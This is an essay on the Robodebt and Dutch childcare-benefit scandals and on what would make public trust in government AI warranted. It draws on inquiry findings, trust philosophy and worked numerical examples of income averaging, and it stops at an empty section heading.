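# Warranted public trust in government AI after automated welfare failures

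## Which automated benefit systems failed, and who investigated them?

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of a computer system to make, or in effect settle, all or part of an official decision. Welfare agencies adopted it early. Human services make up around a third of government spending in Australia, according to the legal scholar Terry Carney (2026, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*), and governments everywhere look for savings in large areas of spending. During the 2010s, several of these systems went badly wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal are the best documented, because official inquiries with strong powers investigated both. Their findings are the natural place to start when asking what would give citizens good reason to trust a government with more capable AI.

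### What a benefits agency decides, and what a computer can do

A benefits agency has to decide whether a person is eligible and how much to pay them. Later it may also have to decide whether it overpaid them and, if so, whether the cause was an honest mistake or fraud. A computer can do parts of each step, such as checking an address against a register, calculating a payment from declared income, comparing that income with tax records, ranking claims for investigation, and sending letters demanding repayment. Fraud is harder to determine automatically because it depends on what the claimant knew and intended, which income records don't show.

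Many of the programs that do this work apply fixed rules that people wrote in advance, such as reducing a payment by a set amount once income passes a threshold. The same data always give the same answer, and anyone who can see the rules can check it. Other agencies use a statistical model, trained on past cases marked correct or incorrect, to give each new claim a risk score. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) points out that programs built from data in this way behave less predictably than hand-written ones and tend to inherit the biases in the data. General-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, is also built from data, but not for a single task. It can read a claimant's letter, summarise a file or draft a decision.

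Robodebt ran on fixed rules and used no advanced AI. Its central calculation, income averaging, divided a person's yearly income equally over fortnights and treated the result as what the person earned in each. The royal commission that investigated the scheme called the automation "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Carney thinks it a stretch to call the scheme automated decision-making at all, because the government took an existing comparison of tax and welfare records and withdrew the people who used to investigate the results.

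### Robodebt, 2015 to 2019

For years Australia's Department of Human Services had compared the income that employers reported to the tax office with the income that benefit recipients declared. Compliance officers reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies, about 20,000 a year. They contacted the recipient, then asked the employer for details if the discrepancy remained. The royal commission describes this older process in the overview of its report, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints.

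In February 2015 the department proposed a much larger plan to pursue some 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years, mostly online and with as little staff time as possible. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, approved the plan's development. The government adopted it in the May 2015 budget, as part of a package it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

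Staff had begun a manual pilot that April, and a limited online release followed in July 2016. In September, without properly evaluating the pilot, the department expanded from around 1,000 recipients to 20,000 letters a week, as many as the reviews it had previously done in a year. If a recipient did not reply, or logged on and confirmed the employer's figure, the system could average the income and raise a debt.

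Within months, in December 2016 and January 2017, the Australian media carried many stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of them from debt collectors, and a report of a young man's suicide. The commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness, cruelty and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income, and later that month the Federal Court declared that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. Refunds and a class-action settlement followed in 2020.

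Estimates of the scale differ somewhat. Carney gives 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. *Accountability and justice*, an older paper that argued for a royal commission before there was one, gives A$1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, of whom the government pursued some 381,000 for repayment. The averaged debts were false in the sense that they had no proper legal foundation, but the commission accepted that some of the people concerned did owe something. Those people could not find out how much they owed or why.

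### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case is messier, and computers played a smaller part in it. Childcare allowance helps parents pay for childcare. Since 2005, the benefits department of the Dutch tax authority has awarded it, paid it and, where necessary, recovered it. Before the system began, the Council of State, which advises the government on bills, recommended a hardship clause so that officials could depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet declined, arguing in effect that the agency should work like a machine and that exceptions would disrupt its work, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020).

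In the spring of 2013 the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had used fake addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. Ministers wanted a tough response, and the tax authority set up a team to pursue the organisers of large-scale fraud. In practice, officials stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents, sometimes without warning and before looking at any individual family. The authority could reclaim a full year's allowance over the slightest administrative error. If officials also judged that a parent had acted with malice or gross negligence, the parent could not get a personal repayment plan and had to repay the debt in 24 equal monthly instalments. Parents who could not keep up with the payments might lose their car or home.

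A self-learning risk model used several dozen indicators to select applications that looked suspect, and staff then checked them by hand. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had processed applicants' nationality in a discriminatory way, at least from March 2016 to October 2018.

The Dutch National Ombudsman reported on 232 of the affected families in August 2017, but the minister responsible at first believed their case was isolated. The country's highest administrative court did not end the "all or nothing" recovery of childcare allowances until October 2019. Parliament's first inquiry reported in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

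In the Dutch child benefits scandal, officials labelled at least 10,000 people as fraudsters, according to an early count in DutchNews' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021). They sometimes demanded repayment of tens of thousands of euros over errors as small as a document sent in late (DutchNews (2023)). The tax office admitted that it had given 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they held two nationalities (DutchNews, *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020)). The authorities took hundreds of children from affected families, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024).

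In the United States, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS between 2013 and 2015 to compare claimants' records with their employers' and issue findings of fraud. Often no official looked at the file, and most of the findings turned out to be wrong.

### Who investigated, and with what powers

Most of what the public knows about Robodebt comes from the royal commission. The Australian government created it in August 2022, with Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, as sole commissioner, and she reported in July 2023. The Law Handbook's *What a royal commission can do* explains that a royal commission can compel people to testify and produce documents. Holmes issued 380 notices for information and documents, received more than 958,000 documents, and heard 115 witnesses. Even so, according to the summary of her report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt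 Scheme*, direct evidence of what had happened was so scarce that she had to reconstruct much of the story from emails and briefing papers.

A royal commission can make findings, recommend changes and refer people to the police or other bodies, but unlike a court, it cannot make binding orders (Law Handbook, *What is a royal commission?*). Holmes made 57 recommendations, and the government could decide whether to follow them.

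The Dutch parliament investigated twice. The 2020 inquiry was quick and narrow. Over eleven days in November, the committee questioned ministers, senior officials and other insiders under oath about what they had known of the hard line on fraud and why it had lasted so long. Its remit excluded lower-ranking officials, blacklists, and risk profiles that included nationality. The committee had no mandate to examine an algorithm, though people often cite its report as an indictment of one. It also complained that central government had been slow, and sometimes incomplete, in handing over information.

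A second, broader inquiry began in 2022 and examined how all this could have happened, including the discriminatory risk profiles and the conduct of parliament. This type of Dutch parliamentary inquiry can require ministers to testify in public, and witnesses who lie risk prosecution for perjury. After 40 hearings, the committee concluded in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (roughly, "Blind to people and justice"; 2024) that cabinet, parliament, the agencies and the courts had all failed. Although it is somewhat awkward for a parliament to judge itself, the committee found that members of parliament had helped to drive the harsh fraud policy and had passed poor laws.

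Anti-corruption bodies investigate only whether a particular person acted corruptly. Holmes had referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of her report. In March 2026 the commission found that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading officials of another department while they prepared the plan for cabinet, the other by misleading the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017 (National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026)). It cleared the other four of corruption, but that finding covers specific events in 2015, 2017 and 2018 and does not mean that the four ran the scheme well or lawfully. The two adverse findings will not lead to trials. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that key admissions made to its investigators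 are inadmissible in criminal proceedings, and that the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

Ombudsmen and auditors are permanent, unlike these inquiries, so in principle they can act while the harm is still going on. An ombudsman handles complaints about public bodies and can also open an investigation on its own initiative, as the Australian Ombudsman did with Robodebt, reporting in April 2017. But an ombudsman depends heavily on the information the agency provides. In the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), Holmes recommended a legal duty on departments to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman, and a power for the Ombudsman to obtain information, equivalent to one the Auditor-General already had. Government auditors can examine a whole programme, whereas a complaint shows only part of it. In March 2020 the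 Dutch government's audit service and an advisory committee showed that the problems extended well beyond the families in the Dutch Ombudsman's report.

All of these bodies are good at establishing who knew what, and when, but they are much weaker on numbers. None of them reviewed the individual debts to work out what each person had really owed, and Holmes herself noted that nobody knows how many of the debts recovered under Robodebt were smaller than the cost of collecting them. They also cannot establish what would have happened without automation, so their reports leave room for argument about what caused the harm.

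### What the inquiries found in common

Three findings recur in both countries. The first is that the burden of proof was reversed, so citizens rather than the agency had to produce evidence, and lost if it was missing. Under Robodebt, recipients had to contradict a figure from the tax office, for periods up to five years back. Dutch law made parents responsible for every detail of a complicated claim, and officials treated small mistakes as fraud.

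The inquiries also found that human review had been removed or had become a formality. Human review here means that an official examines a case with the information, time and authority to reach a different result. Australia removed it deliberately because the predicted savings depended on doing so. The Dutch tax authority still had many officials checking files by hand, but they handled parents in groups and under rules that left little room for individual circumstances.

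The last finding the investigations share is that officials resisted correction. Australian tribunal members ruled repeatedly that averaging alone could not prove a debt, but the department fixed those cases one at a time and kept using the method. Dutch ministers and senior officials put off a remedy for years, partly because they feared the financial and legal consequences, according to the 2020 committee.

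### Was technology the cause?

Many scholars think that calling these failures "automated" puts the blame in the wrong place. Carney cites a 2025 article, subtitled "Why Robodebt Was Not a Techno-Failure", in which the sociologist Paul Henman blames a public service culture too eager to please ministers. Graycar and Masters (2021), in *A failure of artificial intelligence*, call the bureaucratic process malign and say it was meant, directly or collaterally, to harm and stigmatise welfare recipients. *Ignoring harm, saving face*, a 2025 study of senior public servants in the scheme, describes how executives cast doubt on legal advice and sidelined colleagues who raised concerns.

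The chronology strongly supports this view. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before any real system existed, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In the 2015 pilot, staff worked by hand, and they too used the tax office figure to raise a debt when a recipient did not respond. When the online platform failed, the department brought in large numbers of temporary workers to handle enquiries, and the averaging continued. In the Netherlands, the rule that one error could cost a family a year's allowance did not come from a model. Politicians and officials there had wanted a machine-like administration since 2004, and they largely achieved it with human staff and paperwork.

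IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* also quotes the royal commission's finding that the automation at the outset, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". A department that reviews 20,000 files a year with trained officers cannot send 20,000 letters a week without either a computer or a vastly larger staff, and paying that staff would have used up the savings that persuaded cabinet to accept the plan. Automation made a bad policy cheap, at least on paper. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* suggests that a dislike of uncertainty helps explain why so many people kept trusting the system's outputs when they could see its flaws. That is plausible, but harder to show than the effect of automation on the number of letters the department could send.

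Other researchers blame both the technology and the people behind it. The information-systems researchers Clarke, Michael and Abbas, in *Robodebt* (2024), treat the scheme as a socio-technical failure, studying the software together with its political sponsors, its users and the people it was used on. Moynihan, in *Robodebt*, also blames "the algorithm and policies". This seems the most defensible reading. Politicians and administrators adopted the unlawful rule, treated claimants with suspicion and refused to stop, while automation allowed them to apply the rule to so many people. In the Dutch case, a machine-learning model also had some influence on who came under suspicion.

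If that is right, testing the software will not settle whether a later system deserves trust. Robodebt's program had bugs (it sometimes deleted income details that people had already declared), but a flawless version would still have divided annual incomes by the number of fortnights and billed people based on the result. An assessor has to examine the rule the program applies, who must prove what, whether an official can overturn the outcome, and what the agency does when someone shows that the outcome is wrong. The same questions apply to spreadsheets and language models. A point of law finally ended Robodebt. Carney doubts that the safeguards of the time would have ended it without a change of government if the scheme had been lawful but wrong on the facts, or if it had run on a sophisticated learned model with the same political appeal.

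## When is public trust warranted rather than engineered?

Australians who trusted Robodebt in 2016 paid debts that had no proper legal basis, and more suspicion would have served them better. Yet governments tend to treat public trust as something they need more of. In its 2020 white paper on AI, the European Commission described a lack of trust as "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI" and planned rules to create an "ecosystem of trust", as Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt recount in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*.

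### Well-placed trust

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill writes that "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." She argues that people should want to trust the trustworthy and no one else. Trustworthiness here means how competent, honest and reliable a system and the agency behind it are at a stated task. Trust is an attitude of citizens, and it can be present without trustworthiness or absent despite it. O'Neill gave examples of both in a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?* Investors handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and some parents refused the MMR vaccine and left their children at risk of measles.

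O'Neill gives little weight to opinion polls about trust. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said so of journalists. Such answers record attitudes to a whole profession, which people can hold without any evidence. A claimant has to make a narrower judgement about whether to believe a particular letter from a particular agency. To judge that well, she needs evidence of the agency's honesty, competence, reliability and motives. This evidence is hard to get, and O'Neill thinks the difficulty is fundamental, because untrustworthy people and institutions have to hide their untrustworthiness for their deceptions to work.

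The political scientist Russell Hardin had a more specific idea of what people judge when deciding whether to trust, which he called "encapsulated interest" in his 2002 book *Trust and Trustworthiness* (quoted by the research project InterPARES Trust). In his account, I trust you because I think you value our relationship and so have your own reasons to take my interests seriously. This fits a shopkeeper who depends on regular customers, but not a benefits agency, which loses nothing when an unhappy claimant stops dealing with it. Under Robodebt, the budget also counted on recovering money from claimants.

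Hardin argued that trust in government is impossible for most citizens of a large modern state because they cannot know officials' interests. Faulkner (2018), in *Finding Trust in Government*, replies that Hardin has described only the kind of trust that amounts to a prediction. Someone waiting for a friend in a café also thinks the friend ought to turn up, because they made a plan, and presumes the friend will unless there is a particular reason for doubt. Citizens can trust officials in this second way without knowing their interests. Möllering (2013), in *Comment on Hardin, 'Government without trust'*, grants that people may overrate trust in government but considers "impossible" an overstatement.

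Faulkner seems right that this kind of trust exists, but it is less clear how much it helps a claimant after a scandal. The presumption lapses once there are particular reasons for doubt, and Australian and Dutch claimants now have many. The practical question is then Hardin's, about what the agency stands to lose if it wrongs the claimant. Courts, auditors and elections can give it something to lose even where claimants cannot do so by taking their business elsewhere.

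### Trust to do what?

"Do you trust the system?" is too vague to have a good answer. Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, written with two co-authors, make it precise by tying trust to a contract, meaning any stated or implied expectation about what an AI model will do. Their definitions run as follows:

- A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it.
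- A person trusts the model to keep the contract if she believes it is trustworthy in that respect and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. If she sees no risk, there is nothing to trust it with.
- Her trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. In principle, then, someone could change her level of trust by making the model better or worse at keeping the contract.

They take the idea of a contract partly from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, who holds that trust requires a commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* discusses the example of a person who counts on a friend to bring lunch. That person is only relying on the friend, unless the friend has somehow committed to bringing it. Benefit law is a commitment in this sense, because the state has undertaken to pay people what the rules give them and to reclaim only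 what they owe.

Whether trust is warranted then depends on which contract one has in mind. Suppose a cleaner earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims benefit for the second half. Income averaging assigns her A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, including those after she lost her job. A program that produces this figure fulfils the contract "divide yearly income by 26" but breaks the one she cares about, which is to work out what she earned while she was on benefit. Anyone assessing a claim that a government system is "accurate" likewise needs to check which contract the system fulfils.

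Jacovi and Miller illustrate unwarranted trust with the example of an attractive interface. Well-funded projects often have both an attractive interface and a good model, but the interface doesn't make the model's predictions correct. A user who trusts the model because of its interface would keep trusting it even if the model got worse. They cite a case in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving the doctors' accuracy. To find out how much of people's trust is warranted, they suggest measuring it before and after making the model worse or better.

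The same idea separates warranted from engineered trust in a benefits agency. Warranted trust rests on evidence of trustworthiness and would change with that evidence. Engineered trust comes from cues, such as a minister's reassurance or a chatbot's friendly manner, that would work equally well for an untrustworthy system. Reassuring people about a sound system often does no harm at first. Jacovi and Miller accept that trust in a sound model can be unwarranted and still never be betrayed. But the reassurance would keep working after the system had gone wrong, when claimants most needed to notice.

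### The model, the agency and its checkers

*Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust*, a 2024 interview study, found that people use "trustworthy" variously to mean technology that works, operators who behave responsibly, and efforts to calm public fears. For a benefit claimant, it helps to distinguish three objects of trust, because each has its own contract and she may have good reason to trust one but not another.

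A member of the public trusts the model, or the fixed-rule program, to calculate or classify correctly. They expect more of the agency, which should use a lawful rule, have evidence before it demands money, and correct its mistakes. *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Andrews, 2022) lists six questions that should be answerable for every government system, and most of them are about the agency. One is how a person affected by a decision would learn of it, understand it, challenge it and appeal. Andrews also says officials should ask people what would make their relationship with a particular agency trustworthy, rather than assume or demand trust. The institutions that check the agency, such as tribunals, auditors and ombudsmen, have to find wrongdoing and get it stopped.

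During Robodebt, a claimant could reasonably have trusted a tribunal to rule correctly on her own debt, because tribunal members repeatedly found that income averaging did not prove a debt, but she would have been wrong to trust the department to apply the ruling to other claimants.

Jacovi and Miller would not extend their definition this far. They treat trust in an AI developer as trust between people, and they think "warranted" is ill-defined there because a capable and well-meaning person can still fail through bad luck. That concern is fair for a single promise, but it matters less for an agency that handles thousands of similar cases, because luck tends to even out and persistent failure is evidence about the quality of its procedures. One can still ask whether a citizen's trust would fall if those procedures got worse.

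Checkers also need to be checked. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that a regulator can require a system to be transparent without being able to tell whether it is. A checker can also be deceived: one of the people whom Australia's anti-corruption commission investigated over Robodebt had misled the Ombudsman. In a text reproduced by the University of Cambridge, O'Neill concedes that there is no complete answer to the question of who will guard the guardians. All guarantees are incomplete, which is why people need trust. A second checker can still add a good deal if it gets its information independently and has nothing to gain from the agency's good reputation, but it adds very little if it relies on the same briefing as the first.

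### Relying on an agency without trusting it

Most writing about trust in AI is about users who can decline to use it, such as a doctor who can ignore a diagnostic tool or a shopper who can buy elsewhere. Andrews notes that people can choose which private platforms to use and how much information to give them, but have no such choice with government, which can also imprison them or take their children away.

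Faulkner distinguishes reliance from trust. Relying on someone means depending on what they do, and circumstances can force a person into it, but trust has to be willing. A man who fills in an agency's online form because his rent is due depends on the agency completely, yet he may think it incompetent or hostile. In Jacovi and Miller's terms, he is vulnerable to the system but has not accepted the vulnerability. An agency therefore learns very little about trust from how many people use its website or repay a debt when told to.

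A claimant who distrusts the agency cannot switch to another, as she could with a bank. She can keep every payslip, ask for decisions in writing and appeal, all of which takes time, or she can give up a benefit she is legally entitled to.

Forced reliance can nevertheless be safe. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter about a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him without trusting him. Many claimants might reasonably settle for that kind of reliance on a benefits agency, because protections that work only for people who trust the agency don't help those with the best reasons to distrust it.

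### A test for evidence

A citizen cannot tell warranted from engineered trust by how it feels, so she has to look at the evidence behind it. If an untrustworthy agency would have produced a piece of evidence just as readily, that evidence should not change her mind.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Express the starting belief as odds, which are the probability that the agency is trustworthy divided by the probability that it is not. Then:

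new odds = old odds × (share of trustworthy agencies that would produce the evidence ÷ share of untrustworthy agencies that would)

Suppose a citizen starts with a 50% belief that the agency is trustworthy, and that 95% of trustworthy agencies and 90% of untrustworthy ones publish an ethics statement about their AI. The ratio is 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06, so seeing a statement raises her confidence to about 51%. Now suppose that 90% of trustworthy agencies would pass a certain audit and only 20% of untrustworthy ones would. The ratio is 4.5, and if the agency passes, her confidence rises from 50% to about 82%. These numbers, like all those in the table, are illustrative.

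| Evidence | Trustworthy agencies | Untrustworthy agencies | Ratio | Confidence, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes an ethics statement | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Publishes no ethics statement | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Passes the audit | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% |
| Fails the audit | 10% | 80% | 0.125 | 11% |
| Passes at least one of five audits and publishes only that one | almost 100% | 67% | 1.5 | 60% |

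About 28 independent ethics statements would raise a citizen's trust as much as one passed audit. But statements from the same office are not independent, because an office that writes one can easily write more. A missing statement is more informative than a published one, though mostly as a sign of carelessness.

The last row shows why it matters who controls the evidence. An untrustworthy agency has a 20% chance of passing any single audit. If it can quietly commission five independent audits and publish the best, its chance of at least one pass rises to 67%, and the audit loses most of its value. An audit also loses most of its value if it tests the wrong contract. A test of whether Robodebt's software divided incomes correctly would have given the same result whether or not the scheme was lawful.

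Trust after an audit also depends on a person's starting belief. Someone who has already received one false debt might begin with a 20% belief that the agency is trustworthy, and a passed audit would raise that only to about 53%. That would be a reasonable response to her experience, even if the agency saw it as stubbornness. Even 82% is not obviously enough for anyone, because it leaves a nearly one-in-five chance that the agency is untrustworthy, which is a lot when the agency can take money out of someone's next payment.

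Nobody has these percentages, which is the main weakness of this approach. Researchers would need a list of agencies already known to be trustworthy or not, and O'Neill's point about concealment suggests that such a list would be very hard to draw up. In practice, people have to estimate the ratio by asking how hard the evidence would be to fake. Any agency can promise to be fair, but one with something to hide would find it awkward to publish how many debts officials later cancelled or to let an outsider pick which files to inspect.

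Jacovi and Miller set a stricter standard, on which a model should be able to pass an evaluation only if it can keep the contract. No untrustworthy model would pass, and few real audits will achieve this. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (2024) approaches the problem through reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to yield true beliefs. A citizen who is equally reassured by ethics statements and by audits is not using such a process.

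Evidence also has to be usable. O'Neill observes that Britain and other countries spent two or three decades strengthening accountability while polls showed public trust falling. She attributes this partly to the new systems producing material that ordinary people could not assess, such as consent forms that patients sign without understanding them. Simplified versions, such as school league tables, are readable but make assumptions that few people would accept if they saw them. Few claimants will read a technical audit. They may do better relying on a welfare rights adviser or a tribunal to read it for them, but they then have to judge whether that adviser or tribunal is trustworthy too.

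### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers and computer scientists think the phrase "trust in AI" is a mistake. Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, defines trust as a relationship between peers, which rules out software. In Bryson's view, nobody should need to trust AI, because engineers can build it so that its makers can say how likely it is to do its task and can log who did what and why. Bryson also thinks the people behind an AI system should answer for any damage it causes.

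Ryan examines the conditions for trust one at a time and reaches a similar conclusion, that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. A person can have confidence in an AI system, believe that it is competent and be vulnerable to it. But she cannot sensibly feel betrayed by it, and it has no goodwill or sense of obligation towards her. Ryan allows that people can trust the organisations that build and use AI, and worries that calling the technology itself trustworthy lets those organisations avoid responsibility.

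There are two main replies to the view that only moral agents can be trustworthy. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, defend an account on which AI can be trustworthy too. *Beyond the algorithm*, a philosophy paper from March 2026, summarises the account and praises it for keeping trustworthiness distinct from mere reliability. On this account, trustworthiness is a strong disposition to meet one's obligations, and an artefact's obligations come from its functions, both those its designers intended and those it has acquired through a history of successful performance. Goodwill adds to trustworthiness but isn't necessary for it. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design*, a 2023 paper on decision support in childbirth, gives a more modest reply. It agrees that only moral agents can be trustworthy, but suggests that people who call a technology trustworthy are often talking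 indirectly about those who made and deployed it.

The dispute over the word "trust" matters little to a benefit claimant. It is partly about vocabulary, since Ryan's definition excludes Hardin's kind of trust even between human beings, because that kind is only a prediction. The claimant needs the program to perform a stated task reliably, and Bryson and Ryan both accept that machines can do this. They are also clearly right about responsibility, because when a minister blames "the algorithm" for an error, the algorithm cannot apologise, pay compensation or lose an election.

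Bryson is too optimistic about how easily outsiders can find out what happened, at least in welfare cases. She wrote in 2018 that after every fatal crash of a driverless car, the world knew within a week what the car had perceived and why it acted as it did. Robodebt's program was far simpler than a driverless car, but a royal commissioner with legal powers still needed hundreds of thousands of documents to reconstruct what the people around it had done. A claimant can't inspect the logs herself, so she still has to trust someone to tell her what is in them.

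### Distrust and acceptable risk

Another complaint is that attention to trust serves those who want to be trusted, and that citizens are better off suspicious. The *Introduction* to a Russell Sage Foundation volume on trust reports, as one finding of a long research programme, that scepticism or healthy distrust often serves people better than trust. O'Neill partly agrees, as do Jacovi and Miller. For Jacovi and Miller, distrust is warranted when it results from a system's inability to keep its contract, and developers should want users to distrust such a system.

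The complaint is wrong only if it recommends suspicion regardless of the evidence. Blanket distrust has the same flaw as blanket trust, because it would be the same whether the agency were good or bad, and an agency that can't earn trust by improving has one less reason to improve. Distrust also burdens individuals. A single parent can spend her evenings collecting proof in case the agency might later claim she owes a debt, but an auditor with the power to demand files can check the agency on everyone's behalf.

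Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt object that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act in effect treated trustworthiness as acceptability of risk. The proposal banned uses whose risks the Commission considered unacceptable and required high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before they went on the market. It also aimed to promote the uptake of AI.

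*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* (2024) reads the Act more charitably, treating risk categories and the CE mark, the label showing that a product conforms to EU rules, as proxies for trustworthiness. On this view, people can use them as a shortcut because human regulators oversee the certification. That is a reasonable defence of certification in general. Under the evidence test, the mark's value depends on how much more often good systems get it than bad ones.

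It does not fully answer the objection, because a risk can be acceptable overall even if nobody has kept a promise to the people it harms. An imaginary debt system that is wrong in 2% of cases and sends 20,000 letters a week, as many as Robodebt sent in late 2016, would send 400 people a false demand each week. A regulator might weigh the savings against the errors and approve the system, but those people would still need to know whether the agency will look at their evidence and cancel the debt.

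## How did citizens come to have to disprove their debts?

A bank that sues over an unpaid loan has to prove that the customer borrowed the money. Under Robodebt, a person could end up owing the Australian government thousands of dollars because she had not answered a letter. The department reversed the burden of proof without a vote in Parliament, through an office procedure that treated the lack of a reply as if it were evidence.

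### From a yearly income to a debt

Deanna Amato worked for a café throughout the Australian financial year from July 2011 to June 2012. From March 2012 she also qualified for Austudy, a fortnightly benefit for full-time students aged 25 or over, and she reported her café earnings for each fortnight. When she later sued over a Robodebt demand, she and the government set out the undisputed facts in the Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019). It describes the procedure in use from February 2017, which ran roughly as follows:

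1. The department obtained from the tax office the total that employers had paid a person in a past financial year.
2. It multiplied that total by the share of the year she had spent on benefit, so that three months on benefit meant a quarter of the income.
3. It compared the result with the income she had reported and looked for a discrepancy.
4. It sent her a registered letter about the discrepancy and waited 28 days.
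5. If the post office confirmed delivery and she did not respond, a compliance officer spread her earnings evenly over the fortnights of her employment and recalculated her benefit.
6. If this produced a debt of more than A$50, the officer searched her file for an explanation and made two attempts to phone her. If neither helped, the officer treated the average as accurate enough to establish a debt and usually added a penalty.

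The department therefore averaged income twice, once to choose people and again to bill them. A person who had earned most of her money before claiming was likely to show a discrepancy at step 3 because the average did not match her actual pattern of earnings.

The officer could not use the fortnightly income a recipient had declared at the time unless she verified it in conversation. Those declarations were often the only evidence on file of her income in each fortnight, but the department preferred an average that contained no information about any particular fortnight. The yearly total was usually correct, so a recipient could truthfully confirm it online and still get a false debt.

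In September 2017 the department wrote to Amato at an address she had left three years earlier. She no longer received a benefit, so she had no duty to keep her address up to date. The post office reported that the first letter had arrived, and a second came back. Officers left phone messages on 27 and 28 February 2018. Less than an hour after the second message, an officer decided that she owed money. The department divided her income of A$24,811 for the year by 366 days and multiplied it by 14 to get A$949.05 a fortnight, which produced a debt of A$2,924.28 and a penalty of A$291.10. That September the government took her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87. She learned of the debt from her accountant the following January.

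### Why averaging creates false debts

Consider a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight. A claimant can earn A$100 without losing any of it, and every further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. For fortnightly incomes between A$100 and A$1,100, where the benefit runs out,

benefit = 500 − 0.5 × (income − 100)

A casual worker stays on one employer's books all year but gets shifts only in the first 13 fortnights, earning A$2,000 in each, or A$26,000 in total. In the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing, claims the benefit and correctly receives A$500 each time. As with the cleaner in the earlier example, averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight. On that income she should have received only A$50, so the calculation produces an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, for a total debt of A$5,850 that she does not owe.

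The table compares her with two other people who earned A$26,000 that year. All three claimed for the last 13 fortnights, reported no income and received A$500 each time.

| Earnings per fortnight before claiming | Earnings per fortnight while claiming | True debt | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$2,000 | A$0 | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
| A$0 | A$2,000 | A$6,500 | A$5,850 |

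An agency that has only the yearly total and the claimant's reports sees the same record for all three. Under the evidence test for trust, a record that is equally likely whether or not someone owes money gives no reason to think that she does. The total shows that a debt is possible, which gives the agency a reason to ask questions, but the agency cannot calculate from it whether the claimant owes anything.

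Averaging can also hide real overpayments. Someone who is on the benefit all year, and earns A$200 in half the fortnights and nothing in the rest, should lose A$50 in each working fortnight, or A$650 in total. Her average is A$100 a fortnight, which she can earn without losing any benefit, so averaging shows no reduction. The method suits people with steady wages, which benefit recipients often don't have. Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the judgment that approved the class-action settlement, thought this should have been obvious to the senior officials and the responsible minister. Carney adds that the departments already held data contradicting the assumption of stable incomes.

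### Payslips from five years ago

To disprove the debt, the casual worker in the first row has to show what she earned in each of 13 fortnights several years earlier. She may have worked for several businesses, some of which have since closed, and kept no payslips because she had no reason to think she would need them. Old bank statements help only partly, because they show pay after tax and her paydays may not match the benefit fortnights. She can ask a former employer for records, but a café owner may not reply.

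Section 192 of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act allowed the department to compel employers and banks to provide information, but it used this power in Amato's case only in July 2019, a month after she sued. The café answered within a week and the bank within two. Using their records, an official found that the department had overpaid her by A$1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by A$486.64 over two other fortnights. The department waived the A$1.48 and returned her money.

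Two letters could have settled the matter before there was any debt. Sending them in every case would have cost money and given employers a lot of work. The older process involved the same expense and work, though for far fewer files. Robodebt shifted the work of finding evidence from the government to people who had less power to obtain it and had to pay the alleged debt if they failed.

### *Amato v Commonwealth*

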